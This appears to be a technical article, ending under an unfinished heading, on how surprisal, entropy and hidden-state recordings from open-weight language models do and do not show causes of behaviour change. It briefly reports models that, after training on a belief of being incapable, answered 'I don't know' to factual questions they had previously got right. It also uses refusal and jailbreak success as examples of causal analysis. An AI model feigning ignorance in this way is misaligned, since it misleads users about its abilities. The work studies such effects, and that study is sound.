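# What Surprisal, Entropy and Hidden-State Trajectories Show About Why a Language Model's Behaviour Changed

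## What can be recorded from an open-weight model, and what would show a cause

Surprisal, entropy and hidden-state trajectories are measurements taken from a language model while it processes text. Surprisal measures how improbable the token (a word or part of a word) that actually came next was under the model's prediction. Entropy measures how widely the prediction spread probability over the possible next tokens. A hidden-state trajectory is a sequence of the model's internal activation vectors, either across layers at one token or across tokens at one layer. Commercial chat services rarely expose internal activations, so this work relies on open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and alter.

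Much of the interest in these measurements comes from cases where a model's behaviour changes. For example, a model may refuse a request at the start of a long conversation but comply with the same request near the end, or a further-trained copy may flatter users where the original did not. Something in the recordings will differ between the two cases, but that difference isn't always the reason the behaviour changed. To tell whether it is, we need to know where each number comes from and what evidence would show that it reflects a cause.

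### From text to a next-token prediction

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A tokeniser first splits the text into tokens from a fixed vocabulary, which has about 32,000 tokens in Mistral-7B and about 128,000 in Llama-3.1-8B. The model looks up a vector for each token and passes these vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention part, which lets each token's vector take in information from earlier tokens, and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), which then transforms each vector separately.

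Neither part replaces the vector; each adds to it. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of interpretability research, write this for layer $\ell$ as

$$h'_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}), \qquad h_\ell = h'_\ell + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell),$$

leaving out the normalisation steps that rescale the vectors. So $h_\ell$ equals the initial token vectors plus everything that attention and the MLPs have added up to that layer. This running sum is the residual stream, and its value at one token position after one layer is a hidden state. Newer models such as Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 use other designs inside the two parts, but the adding stays.

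After the last layer $L$, the model normalises the hidden state and multiplies it by an unembedding matrix $U$. That gives the logits, one raw score $z_v$ for each token $v$ in the vocabulary, and the softmax function turns them into probabilities:

$$z = U\,\mathrm{LN}(h_L), \qquad p(v) = \frac{e^{z_v}}{\sum_w e^{z_w}}.$$

To generate text, software uses $p$ to choose the next token, appends it, and runs the model again. It either samples the token according to the probabilities or always takes the most probable one (greedy decoding).

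Trajectories come from the hidden states, before the model computes the logits. Surprisal, entropy and divergence come from the output distribution $p$. Surprisal also requires the token that actually followed, and divergence measures how far two such distributions differ. These three measures therefore reflect the network's computation only as far as it shows up in its output distributions, and Barez and colleagues stress that models with identical outputs can run very different computations.

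### Recording on generated text and on fixed text

Each token in these models attends only to itself and earlier tokens, so the hidden state at position $t$ depends only on tokens 1 to $t$. As *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) explains, one pass over a finished text therefore gives a well-defined last-layer state at every position. The same pass gives a next-token distribution at every position, so a researcher can feed in any text and record the model's prediction at each point, a procedure called teacher forcing. The alternative is to use on-policy text, which the measured model generates itself.

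On-policy recordings show what the model does, but two of them soon stop being comparable. In *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) ran models with greedy decoding on the same questions and varied only the type of graphics processor, the number of processors and the batch size (how many requests the machine handles together). In one pair of runs, the answers matched until the first run gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%, while the second gave "have" 46.65% and "know" 46.64%. The answers diverged from that token on, so every later surprisal value and hidden state belonged to a different text. A gap in average entropy between two on-policy answers may therefore reflect only what each answer was about.

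Teacher forcing removes this problem by holding the text fixed, but the model might never write that text under one of the conditions. The text also tends to be less surprising under whichever condition produced it. For example, in *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026) gave the open-weight model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct a system prompt (a standing instruction ahead of the conversation) to love a particular animal, and had it continue sequences of numbers. They then scored held-out sequences under different prompts. The average loss, which is average surprisal, was 0.410 under the prompt that had generated the sequences and 0.523 under an empty one. They also prove that, in expectation, no other prompt can give a lower loss than the generating prompt. The direction of the gap is therefore expected from how the sequences were generated, and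 isn't evidence that the model has difficulty with numbers under an empty prompt.

### Changed context and changed weights

The distribution $p$ depends on the context and the weights, so a behavioural change (a measured difference in the model's outputs) can come from either. A longer conversation or a new system prompt changes only the context. Post-training, the supervised fine-tuning or reinforcement learning that follows the initial next-token training, changes the weights, and a researcher can then test the old and new weights on the same context.

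Hu and colleagues produced the same trait by prompting and by fine-tuning. With the animal-loving prompt, the model named the target animal as its favourite in 98% of answers, averaged over four animals, against 4% with an empty prompt. A copy of the model fine-tuned on the number sequences can acquire the same preference without a prompt, an effect that researchers call subliminal learning. The answer "cats" would not show which model gave it. But the prompted model has the instruction in its context, where attention at every later token can draw on it, whereas the fine-tuned model has no such text and its altered weights act on every input. The two routes are also not interchangeable, since some datasets contained enough information for Hu and colleagues to recover a prompt naming the animal but produced no preference in the model that they fine-tuned in the standard way.

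If the model version and the system prompt change at the same time, comparing behaviour before and after cannot show how much of the difference each change caused.

### Why an internal difference is no discovery

If the weights and numerical settings are fixed, the distribution $p$ is a function of the final hidden state, which is a function of the states one layer earlier, and so on down to the tokens. Equal states would give equal distributions, so we know without an experiment that whenever $p$ differs between two inputs, the final hidden state also differs, as does at least one activation at every earlier layer.

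The proviso about numerical settings is needed because computers round. With rounding, $(a+b)+c$ need not equal $a+(b+c)$, and different setups add in different orders. Yuan and colleagues tested a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model on competition mathematics across twelve hardware and batch configurations. In a common 16-bit number format, its accuracy varied with a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points; in 32-bit arithmetic, the variation disappeared. They attribute the reordering to the scheduling of parallel threads. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, from September 2025, disputes this explanation. It argues that identical batches give identical results every time, but a different batch size changes the order of addition, and on a shared server the batch size depends on other people's traffic. Under either explanation, someone comparing two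 recordings can avoid an unintended third change by keeping hardware, software, precision and batch size constant.

Hidden states differ even when behaviour is the same. In *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) prove that in a standard transformer any two different prompts almost surely produce different hidden states at the last token. The proof treats the squared distance between the two states as a function of the weights. This function is real-analytic, so it is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of measure zero. Some weights separate the two prompts, so it is not zero everywhere. Random initialisation therefore avoids the set where the distance is zero with probability one, and gradient descent cannot move the weights into it. The same researchers compared the last-token states of 100,000 prompts, about 5 billion pairs,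 and found no two alike in any model they tried. They also reconstructed prompts exactly from the hidden states. Hu and colleagues extend the theorem to next-token distributions, which also almost surely differ between any two prompts, though the difference may be tiny.

The guaranteed difference between two states may be very small. *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness* (2025) also reports no exact collisions, but finds that the worst-case separation between states can shrink substantially with longer contexts and with aggressive quantisation (storing weights at low precision).

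Hidden states differ between any two prompts, including pairs that get the same answer, so finding a change doesn't show which difference matters. *Interpreting Language Model Hidden States at Scale* (2026) describes runs on explicit and implicit versions of the same prompts, in which the experimenters added the full difference between the two hidden states to the implicit run. At the final layer, this reproduced the explicit prompt's output to within half a percent on all three models tested. The experimenters rightly used the result as a check that their method worked. The final state determines the output, so adding the full difference there has to succeed, and its success doesn't show which part of the vector changed the output or where in the network that part arose.

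Measures taken from the output are no more reliable, because prompts that give the same text almost the same surprisal can lead to very different behaviour. Hu and colleagues also used several search methods to look for prompts that would make the number sequences less surprising. One method, GBDA, produced gibberish prompts that cut the average loss from 0.523 to 0.452, and the model named the target animal 9% of the time under them. Another, LARGO, produced readable prompts with a loss of 0.445, and the model named the animal 80% of the time.

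When the weights change, a changed prediction doesn't always imply a changed final hidden state. Two models could have identical final hidden states and still produce different logits because their unembedding matrices $U$ differ. But much fine-tuning trains only small add-on matrices (LoRA) for the attention and MLP weights, and leaves the final normalisation and $U$ unchanged. In those cases, a changed prediction does imply a changed final hidden state.

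### Three rungs of causal evidence

In *Position*, a paper on causal claims in interpretability, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) sort the available evidence using a ladder that the computer scientist Judea Pearl devised for causal questions in general. Their running example is refusal, where a model declines a harmful request.

| Rung | Question about refusal | A positive result supports | It does not support |
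|---|---|---|---|
| Association | Do certain activations go together with refusal? | One can decode refusal from this layer | The model represents refusal here, or this layer computes it |
| Intervention | Does altering the activations bring refusal about? | Altering this layer changes refusal under the conditions tested | This is *the* refusal mechanism, or the effect will hold for new jailbreaks |
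| Counterfactual | On one prompt where a jailbreak succeeded, which activation change would have produced refusal? | In this run, that change would have produced refusal | The same change would work on other prompts |

The first rung compares $p(y \mid h)$, how often refusal $y$ occurs given activations $h$, with the overall rate $p(y)$. The second uses $p(y \mid do(h := \tilde h))$, where "do" means the experimenter sets the activations to $\tilde h$ instead of waiting for them to occur. Evidence on one rung does not justify a claim on the next.

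Logging activations, inspecting logits and probing (training a simple classifier to read a property from hidden states) all belong to the first rung. Joshi and colleagues give the standard reason for caution, which is that an earlier layer may encode something else that influences both the recorded activation and the refusal. For example, if a direction in layer 20 predicts refusal only because swearing in the prompt affects both, deleting the direction would not change the refusals.

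Changing the prompt or editing the weights, by contrast, is an intervention. Explanations of behavioural change most easily go wrong here when they treat one effect of an intervention as the cause of another. If a researcher reruns the same weights on the same requests with one sentence added to the context, and the refusals vanish while entropy rises, that is good evidence that the sentence caused both changes. It does not show that the rise in entropy, or whatever lies behind it, helped to remove the refusals. The link between entropy and refusal is still only an association. To test whether it is causal, the researcher has to alter the internal state itself, for instance by steering, which adds a chosen vector to the hidden states as the model runs, or by activation patching, which replaces activations in one run with those from another. Conversations picked from usage logs are even weaker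 evidence of a cause, because people who talk to a model for hours may also ask it for different things.

The counterfactual rung concerns a single run. In an example from Joshi and colleagues, a model reads "The Eiffel Tower is in" and outputs "Paris". The counterfactual question is what it would have output on that run if layer 5 had held the values it takes for "The Colosseum is in". Pearl's method for answering this has three steps: infer from the observed run whatever else determined the result, set the activation, and recompute the output with those other factors unchanged. Joshi and colleagues hold that ordinary patching performs only the second step, so most claims in the field that are presented as counterfactual are actually interventional.

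That verdict looks too strict for one narrow case. If the weights, tokens, numerical settings and any random seed are fixed, a forward pass has no hidden circumstances left to infer, so rerunning the prompt with layer 5 replaced shows what the model would have done on that prompt. The verdict seems justified when the claim is about a concept, such as "had the model not registered the request as harmful, it would have complied." Testing that claim requires deciding which change to the vector counts as "not registering", and several candidates may fit the evidence equally well.

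Joshi and colleagues examined 186 claims in 50 interpretability papers and judged that the wording of 53.5% could be read as a stronger causal claim than the method allowed. Excusing merely conventional phrasing lowers the figure to 47%. Usually the wording was one rung too high, as when a paper used a phrase like "the circuit" after an intervention. In 12.4% of all claims it was two rungs too high, typically because a paper used a probe and wrote "the model encodes". The language model Claude Opus 4.5 did the primary annotation under human oversight, and seven language models agreed only moderately on which rung a claim's wording belonged to. The count measures how a reader could take the sentences, and Joshi and colleagues warn against treating it as evidence that the findings are wrong.

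## Surprisal: how unlikely the model found each token

The surprisal of a token is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave it, given all the tokens before it:

$$s(x_t) = -\log p(x_t \mid x_{<t}).$$

Surprisal is measured in bits when computed with base-2 logarithms, and in nats when computed with natural logarithms, which most software uses. One nat is about 1.44 bits. A token with probability 0.5 has a surprisal of 1 bit (0.69 nats), and one with probability 0.001 has about 10 bits (6.9 nats). Each additional bit corresponds to half the probability, so a fall from 0.5 to 0.25 adds one bit, as does a fall from 0.002 to 0.001. Despite the name, surprisal doesn't show whether the model represents surprise internally.

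### From one token to a whole answer

The probability of a text is the product of its tokens' probabilities, each given the tokens before it, so the surprisal of a text, or of a word that spans several tokens, is the sum of its tokens' surprisals. Suppose an answer has three tokens, to which the model gives probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.5. Their surprisals are 1, 2 and 1 bits, so the answer's surprisal is 4 bits, which corresponds to a probability of 1/16.

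Dividing the total by the number of tokens $N$ gives the average surprisal, and exponentiating the average gives the perplexity:

$$\mathrm{PPL} = \exp\Big(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N} \log p(x_t \mid x_{<t})\Big).$$

The perplexity of the three-token answer is about 2.5, as if the model had chosen among 2.5 equally likely tokens at each step. Hu and colleagues measured average losses of 0.410 and 0.523 on number sequences. If these are in nats, they correspond to perplexities of about 1.5 and 1.7. The inverse of perplexity is the geometric mean of the token probabilities. *Confidence scores for gated automation of large language models* (2026) uses this mean as a measure of a model's confidence in its answer.

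Total surprisal is the better measure of how likely an answer is. *Technical Manual for Toolkit for Confidence-Corpus Consistency, Corpus Absorption and Rule Learning* (2026) points out that a per-token average isn't the probability of any event. But unless the scored text includes an ending, the total gives the probability that the output *begins* with the answer, so the probability of "2" can include that of "20". The toolkit prevents this by adding a newline to every candidate and scoring that as well.

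Ordinary words have the same problem. Many tokenisers attach a space to the word after it, so a word's own tokens don't mark where the word ends. *Leading Whitespaces of Language Models' Subword Vocabulary Pose a Confound* (2024) proves that the resulting word probabilities can add up to more than 1. For example, if a model were certain to write "car" and then "pet", both "car" and "carpet" would get probability 1.

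### Scoring one fixed answer under two contexts

To find out whether a change of context made some reply more likely, a researcher can score that reply under both contexts and subtract. *A Mechanistic Analysis of In-Context Learning and Out-of-Context Hallucination* (2026) writes this as a sum over the tokens of the reply $y$. With $c$ for the old context and $c'$ for the new one, it is

$$\Delta(y) = \log p(y \mid c') - \log p(y \mid c) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \big[\log p(y_t \mid c', y_{<t}) - \log p(y_t \mid c, y_{<t})\big].$$

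A positive value means the reply has become less surprising. The individual terms of the sum show which tokens account for the shift. In a refusal, for example, most of the shift may come from the opening words, after which the rest is very predictable in either context. The same token-by-token subtraction can compare two versions of the weights, as long as both use the same tokeniser.

The scored text can be a very short reply or a passage of ordinary text. *Reset Is Not Recovery* (2026), which studies whether models recover from false statements earlier in a conversation, scores only the letter of each answer option, so sampling adds no random variation. *A scaling law of contextual persistence in human language* (2026) measures the perplexity of a fixed 30-token passage given between 0 and 1,024 of the tokens before it, once in their original order and once shuffled. The shuffled run is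 a useful control for studying long conversations because it separates the effect of having certain words in the context from the effect of their meaning when read in order.

Scoring can pick up shifts that sampling would miss. If a reply's probability rises from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000, its surprisal falls by 3.3 bits. Yet 100 samples drawn after the change still have a 90% chance of not including it, and greedy decoding will give the same output as before if the most likely token at each step is unchanged. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) treats probabilities between $10^{-5}$ and $10^{-9}$ as too small to estimate by plain sampling. The paper is about rare inputs, but for one known prompt and one known reply, a single pass gives even a probability that small. However, the researcher must already know which reply to score, whereas sampling can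 turn up behaviour that nobody thought to look for.

Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, measured how well log-probabilities reveal changes to a model. They made 290 altered copies of five open-weight models by fine-tuning, adding noise or deleting weights. Their test sends the letter "x" and compares the log-probabilities of possible first tokens, averaged over ten requests because identical requests don't return identical values. It detected changes as small as one step of fine-tuning. It also reliably detected the deletion of about one weight in a thousand, whereas a method that compared sampled texts needed half the weights to be deleted. Over all the altered copies, the test scored 0.915 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect detection, against 0.670 for sampled texts. A 100-question algebra exam scored 0.878, with overlapping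 confidence intervals, but cost far more to run. Chauvin and colleagues do not try to distinguish between sources of change, and a new system prompt or graphics processor could produce a positive result just as new weights would.

The surprisal of fixed replies can also show how further training has changed a model. Wu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them*, trained ten open-weight models on brief reactions to everyday events, such as a late bus. The reactions were written from one of six beliefs about the self, such as being incapable. They then presented new situations with six ready-made replies each and counted the reply with the lowest average surprisal per token as the model's choice. On kinds of question that the training had not covered, the share of choices matching the trained belief rose from chance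 (16.7%) to between 31% and 41%. The models generated no text for this test, but separate tests showed that their behaviour had also changed. On factual questions that the models had previously got right, "I don't know" was roughly three to six times as common after training on the belief of being incapable as after training on the belief of being capable.

### Ordinal surprisal curves

In March 2026, Katz adapted the method to rating scales in *Extending Minimal Pairs with Ordinal Surprisal Curves and Entropy Across Applied Domains*. Katz ends the prompt just before a rating from 1 to 5 or 1 to 9 and records the surprisal of every digit on the scale. Plotting these values against the scale gives a curve whose lowest point is the most likely rating under the model. The curve's shape shows whether neighbouring ratings were nearly as likely.

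One task was to rate how technological an entity is, from 1 to 9. Given only "The virus was detected", all four Qwen2.5 models that Katz tested assigned the lowest surprisal to a rating of 1. When the sentence described a computer virus that corrupted files and spread through email attachments, the lowest-surprisal rating rose to 9 in the two 14-billion-parameter models and to 7 in the 7-billion model, but stayed at 1 in the 3-billion model. Across 90 entities, the 14-billion models' ratings differed from the expected ones by about 1.4 points on average and the 3-billion model's by almost 3, though the expected ratings came from a single researcher.

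The rating scale can matter as much as the model. Katz used 30 pairs of sentences that shared key phrases, one figurative and one literal, and checked whether the figurative sentence got the higher rating for metaphor. On a five-point scale, the 14-billion-parameter base model succeeded in 95.0% of cases and its instruction-tuned counterpart in 66.7%. Katz suggests that instruction tuning may distort the surprisal values. On a nine-point scale, however, the figures were 70.0% and 68.3%, so nearly all of the gap between the models depended on the scale.

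A curve also leaves out every answer that isn't on the scale. To compare options, Katz rescales their probabilities so that they add up to 1. This keeps their order but loses their total probability. Five digits that total 90% and five that total 2% can give the same rescaled curve, although in the second case the model would almost always have written something else.

### What one number mixes together

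A reply's surprisal depends on its wording, format and length as well as its content. Suppose someone asks a model whether an essay is good, and a researcher measures the surprisal of the answer "Yes". The table gives invented probabilities for the start of the reply before and after two different changes.

| Start of the reply | Before | Model becomes more critical | Model becomes more effusive |
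|---|---|---|---|
| "Yes" | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| "Absolutely" | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.40 |
| "No" | 0.40 | 0.70 | 0.40 |
| Anything else | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Surprisal of "Yes" | 1.3 bits | 3.3 bits | 3.3 bits |

Both changes raise the surprisal of "Yes" by exactly 2 bits, but the critical model approves of the essay far less often than before, while the effusive one approves just as often in warmer words. Measuring the surprisal of "No" as well would distinguish the two models, because it falls by 0.8 bits in the critical model and doesn't change in the effusive one.

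The effusive model shows how probability can be split among synonymous answers. Differences in form alone can also split it, since "Paris", "paris" and "PARIS" compete, as do versions with and without a leading space. Holtzman and colleagues called this problem surface form competition in 2021 and showed that the most probable answer string need not be the one with the correct meaning. *Lexical Redefinition Reveals Context-Sensitive Instruction Following* (2026) reduces the problem by adding up the probabilities of four forms of each word (with and without a capital, and with and without a leading space). This method cannot cover paraphrases, because there is no complete list of them.

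The output format also affects surprisal. In early trials, Katz asked whether a label applied to a survey response and found "No" consistently less surprising than "Yes", even where the label seemed to fit. When the output is structured data, most of its tokens may have little to do with the answer. In *Confidence scores for gated automation of large language models*, four-fifths of the generated tokens belonged to the data format or to a longer explanatory field, so an average over the whole output mostly reflects those tokens.

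Some of this cancels when the same reply appears on both sides of the subtraction. *Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options* (2026) scored multiple-choice answers both by their letter and by their full text. The two methods gave accuracies 2 to 3 percentage points apart, but the shift between experimental conditions was almost identical. The effect doesn't cancel when the change being studied alters the format itself, as post-training often does by teaching a model to open its replies in a certain way.

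Length doesn't matter when comparing the same reply across two conditions, since the number of tokens is the same. It matters when comparing replies of different lengths, because each extra token can only add to the total surprisal. Averaging per token doesn't solve this, because averages favour long replies. *Semantic-guided Diverse Decoding for Large Language Model* (2025) found that later tokens in a response tend to be more predictable, with the average log-probability rising by about 0.15 for every ten tokens after the twentieth. *Evaluating Ukrainian Grammatical Competence in Language Models* (2026) compares correct and incorrect sentences by both total and average, and treats a disagreement between the two as informative. It also asks the models directly which sentence is correct, since assigning a sentence a high probability and judging it correct when asked are different abilities.

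### How a leading space reversed a result

A space at the start of a text can decide a study's conclusion. Taguchi (2026), in *Separating causal texts from non-causal texts is not evidence of entropy production*, re-examined a measure that the physicist T. Sagawa had proposed for comparing a text with the same sentences in reverse order:

$$\Delta_{\text{block}} = \frac{\log P(x) - \log P(\tilde{x})}{L},$$

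where $x$ is the written text, $\tilde{x}$ the reversed one and $L$ the number of tokens. This is a difference in surprisal per token. Sagawa had found it larger for four-sentence texts in which each sentence states a consequence of the one before than for texts whose sentences are independent.

Taguchi calculated the measure for all 24 possible orders of the four sentences and ranked the written order among them, from 0 to 1. Even a non-causal text may rank above the middle, because its author produced the sentences in that order. Taguchi therefore took the median rank of the non-causal texts, minus 0.5, as the part due to authorship, and the additional rank of the causal texts as the part due to causal order. For Qwen3-4B-Base, the authorship part was 0.021 and the causal part was 0.292, so causal order accounted for 93% of the total.

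This share was 71% to 93% on Sagawa's texts across five autoregressive models (four sizes of GPT-2, and Qwen3-4B-Base) when each text began with an added space, as in Sagawa's procedure. Without the space, it fell to 10% to 19%. Taguchi repeated the comparison on two new collections. Their causal structure was set first, then language models wrote the texts and other models checked them. Across all the collections, the share without the space was 0% to 21%.

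| How the reordered text became tokens | Causal share, Sagawa's texts | Causal share, new texts |
|---|---|---|
| Space added at the start, then blocks of tokens reordered | 71–93% | 62–127% |
| No space added, blocks of tokens reordered | 10–19% | 0–21% |
| No space added, sentences reordered as text and tokenised afresh | 62–93% | 67–111% |

(Shares above 100% occur where the authorship part is negative.)

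The problem comes from cutting a tokenised text into blocks and rearranging them. The last row shows that the missing space does no harm by itself. "The" at the start of a text and "The" after a space are different tokens. If the original text has no leading space, its opening sentence keeps a start-of-text token when it moves to the middle, and the sentence that replaces it opens with a mid-text token. As a result, 18 of the 24 orders of a text (median length 59 tokens for GPT-2) contain two tokens that the tokeniser would never have put there, while the written order contains none.

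Two misplaced tokens can have a large effect on the ranks. The six orders that begin with the original first sentence have no misplaced tokens, while their reversals have two, which inflates the measure for these six. If that advantage outweighed everything else, they would take the top six places whatever the text was about, and the written order would have an average rank of 0.875. Taguchi's non-causal texts had median ranks between 0.81 and 0.90 under this procedure. Because the artefact raises the ranks of all texts alike, it leaves little for causal order to explain. An earlier version of the paper used these token sequences and concluded that causal order explained little; Taguchi has withdrawn it.

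Even after the correction, the measure may respond to any order that the content dictates, because Taguchi did not test texts whose events follow one another in time without causing one another. Sagawa interpreted the measure as "entropy production", a thermodynamic quantity that is zero for reversible processes. Taguchi argues against this interpretation because a related measure that does have this zero point barely separated the two kinds of text.

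The same fault can occur in an ordinary comparison of two contexts, where the prompt meets the scored answer. If only one prompt ends in a space, the answer may begin with an unnatural token in only one condition. Comparing the token IDs on both sides of the join will reveal this, and should be done before looking at any surprisal values.

### Why the source of a shift stays open

If the same tokens are scored both times and only the context or the weights differ, a difference in surprisal shows that the change made the model more or less likely to produce that text. It does not show what inside the model produced the effect.

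Psycholinguists have debated a similar gap. John Hale proposed in 2001 that a word is harder to read the higher its surprisal, and Roger Levy generalised the idea in 2008. Levy proved that a word's surprisal equals the size of the update it causes in a reader's beliefs about everything still uncertain, including the sentence's structure. Surprisal is the same whichever structures those beliefs concern. In *Syntactic Belief Update as the Driver of Garden Path Processing Difficulty*, Zhou, Stanojević and Hale (2026) therefore call surprisal a causal bottleneck, meaning that whatever happens in the reader affects difficulty only through surprisal. They consider this a weakness. In "The old man the boat", readers slow down sharply when they find that "man" is a verb, and surprisal from language models badly underpredicts the delay. Surprisal can be split into an update of beliefs about structure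 and a remainder for the word itself, and Zhou and colleagues found that a measure of this kind of structural update fits the reading times better. Two words can require similar structural updates but differ greatly in surprisal, as "cat" and "table" do after "The dog chased the".

In *Surprisal Theory is Tautological (without Rational Grounding)*, Cotterell (2026) makes the more radical objection that, under mild conditions, any pattern of reading difficulty $d$ matches the surprisal of some language model, up to a constant for each context. That model gives each word a probability proportional to $e^{-d}$. A good fit is therefore evidence for the theory only if there were independent reasons for choosing the model. Cotterell cites a practical example, *An Existence Proof for Neural Language Models That Can Explain Garden-Path Effects* (2026), in which researchers fine-tuned models on reading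 times until their surprisal reproduced the garden-path delays.

Language models can reach similar surprisal values through different internal processing. Buxó-Lugo, De Santo and colleagues (2026), in *surprisal is Not a Theory*, compared GPT-2 and Pythia-160M on words that people had supplied to complete sentences. The two models' final probabilities correlated at 0.92, but across layers, Pythia's probabilities for these words rose gradually, while GPT-2's changed sharply just before the output. Some internal changes barely affect surprisal. He, Homan and Hinzen (2026), in *Linguistic boundaries emerge from pressure-constrained processing dynamics*, found that sentence endings helped explain reading times and the geometry of hidden states, but contributed much less to surprisal.

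Within a single model, too, different causes can produce the same shift. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) models the log odds that a model adopts one persona over another as

$$\log o = a\,m + b + \gamma N^{1-\alpha},$$

where $m$ is the strength of a steering vector added to the hidden states, $N$ is the amount of context supporting the persona, $b$ is the model's initial leaning, and $a$, $\gamma$ and $\alpha$ are fitted constants. Log odds are a difference between two surprisals. Because the terms simply add, a shift of 2 nats could come from more examples in the prompt, from stronger steering or from some of each, and the total gives no way to divide it up.

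Wu and colleagues used a further control to separate two such causes. Replies expressing a belief became more likely both when they trained the belief into a model and when they only described it in the prompt as a persona. They then controlled for how similar each reply was in meaning to the training text. This reduced the prompt's effect from 0.28 to 0.02 on their scale, but a clear effect of training remained, at 0.51. Similarity to the training text could therefore account for the effect of the persona prompt but not for that of training, a difference that was not apparent from the likelihood scores alone.

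## Entropy: how uncertain the next-token prediction is

Surprisal needs a token to score, but entropy doesn't. Entropy is the surprisal to expect from the next token, averaged over every token $v$ that could come next, with each weighted by its probability:

$$H_t = -\sum_v p(v \mid x_{<t}) \log p(v \mid x_{<t}).$$

Entropy is zero when one token has all the probability. It is highest when every token is equally likely, at about 17 bits (11.8 nats) for a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens. Entropy depends only on the prediction, so a researcher can record it at the end of a prompt, before the model has written anything.

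When a model samples from its full distribution, average surprisal and average entropy are nearly equal over long texts, so recording both adds little. On fixed text they can differ widely, for example when the model assigns nearly all the probability to one token (low entropy) but the text continues with another (high surprisal).

### Opposite answers with the same entropy

Suppose a model answers a yes-or-no question, and two different changes alter its prediction as follows.

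| Prediction | "Yes" | "No" | Entropy | Surprisal of "Yes" | Greedy answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.47 bits | 0.15 bits | Yes |
| After change A | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.47 bits | 3.32 bits | No |
| After change B | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.97 bits | 0.74 bits | Yes |

Change A reverses the model's behaviour but leaves entropy unchanged. Entropy depends only on the probability values, not on which token has which value, so swapping probabilities between tokens does not change it. Stable entropy is therefore not evidence that behaviour stayed the same. Change B doubles the entropy, yet greedy decoding gives the same answer as before.

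Averaging over a reply can also hide the choice that matters. If a 100-token refusal contains one even choice between refusing and complying, and every other token is certain, its average entropy is 0.01 bits per token.

Entropy also mixes different kinds of choice. Papamichalis and Ruane (2026), in *What Does Chain-of-Thought Entropy Measure?*, study the step-by-step reasoning that models write before an answer. They divide the vocabulary into "scaffold" tokens (connectives such as "wait" and "thus", plus formatting) and everything else, which they call content. If $s$ is the total probability of the scaffold tokens, then

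$$H = H_b(s) + s\,H^{S} + (1-s)\,H^{C}.$$

The first term is the entropy of the two-way choice between scaffold and content. $H^S$ is the entropy over which scaffold token comes next, given that one does, and $H^C$ is the same for content. In a constructed example, the next token at one position has an even chance of being a connective, and several connectives are possible, but the content is almost certain ($H^C = 0.08$ nats). At a second position, the content is much less certain ($H^C = 1.34$ nats). Total entropy is higher at the first position, even though $H^C$ there is about a sixteenth as large as at the second.

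The problem also occurs outside constructed examples. Papamichalis and Ruane measured how many of the 20% of positions with the highest entropy were in that group because of the scaffold. The share was 26% to 41% in models with extra mathematical training or distilled from a reasoning model, compared with 0% to 3% in GPT-2 and Pythia. These figures depend on which tokens count as scaffold. Still, a rise in entropy after post-training may partly reflect a wider choice of connectives, which matters because some reinforcement-learning methods use high-entropy tokens to decide where to apply updates.

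An answer can have low entropy and still be wrong. *AlphaDiana* (2026) measured average entropy while the model Gemma-4-31B-IT answered exam questions through several harnesses, the software that connects a model to its tools. With no harness, and with the OpenCode harness, many wrong answers were long and had low entropy. With the ZeroClaw harness, wrong answers had higher entropy than right ones. The paper calculated entropy from only the most probable tokens at each step, rescaling their probabilities to add up to 1, so the values leave out any uncertainty spread over the rest of the vocabulary.

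### Uncertainty over words and over meanings

A model that answers a question about the capital of France with "Paris", "It's Paris" or "France's capital Paris" is uncertain only about wording. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, measure uncertainty about meaning instead. They sample ten answers to a question and use a language model to check which answers entail each other in both directions. Answers that do so form one cluster $c$. They then add up the probability in each cluster and compute the entropy over clusters:

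$$H_{\text{sem}} = -\sum_c p(c) \log p(c).$$

If the model's probabilities are not available, the share of samples in each cluster works about as well.

Across 30 combinations of models and tasks, semantic entropy predicted wrong answers with an average score of 0.790, compared with 0.691 for entropy that ignored meaning (0.5 is guessing). The result depends on how the answers are clustered by meaning. When one model was asked when a television service had launched, it sometimes gave only the year, 1998, and sometimes the full date, 1 October 1998. The method put these two forms in different clusters, so the model looked uncertain even though its answers agreed.

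Farquhar and colleagues point out that semantic entropy cannot detect errors that a model makes consistently. Post-training can make this problem much worse. *The Alignment Tax* (Liu, 2026) sampled ten answers to each of 790 questions from TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions. On 40% of the questions, all ten answers fell into one cluster. Semantic entropy is then zero whether the answer is right or wrong, so it scored exactly 0.500 on those questions, which is chance level. Average token entropy scored 0.603, a weak but real signal. The 40% figure comes from clustering answers by shared word pairs, and clustering them by embeddings (vectors that represent meaning) gave 79%.

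Variety of wording and variety of meaning can move in opposite directions. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, sampled 16 outputs per prompt from successive versions of the open-weight model Olmo 3. On story-writing prompts, a measure of varied wording rose from 0.23 in the base model to 0.80 in the final reasoning model, while the average distance in meaning between stories fell from 0.54 to 0.20. Both are measures of sampled text, not of token entropy. *The Invisible Leash* (2025) measured token entropy and the entropy of the final answers in 32 sampled responses per question. According to Liu, it found that reinforcement learning with automatically checkable rewards raised token entropy and lowered answer entropy.

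Semantic entropy, like token entropy, can stay the same when a model's behaviour changes. If a model always complies before a change and always refuses after it, its semantic entropy can be zero both times.

### Why entropy drifts during a long reply

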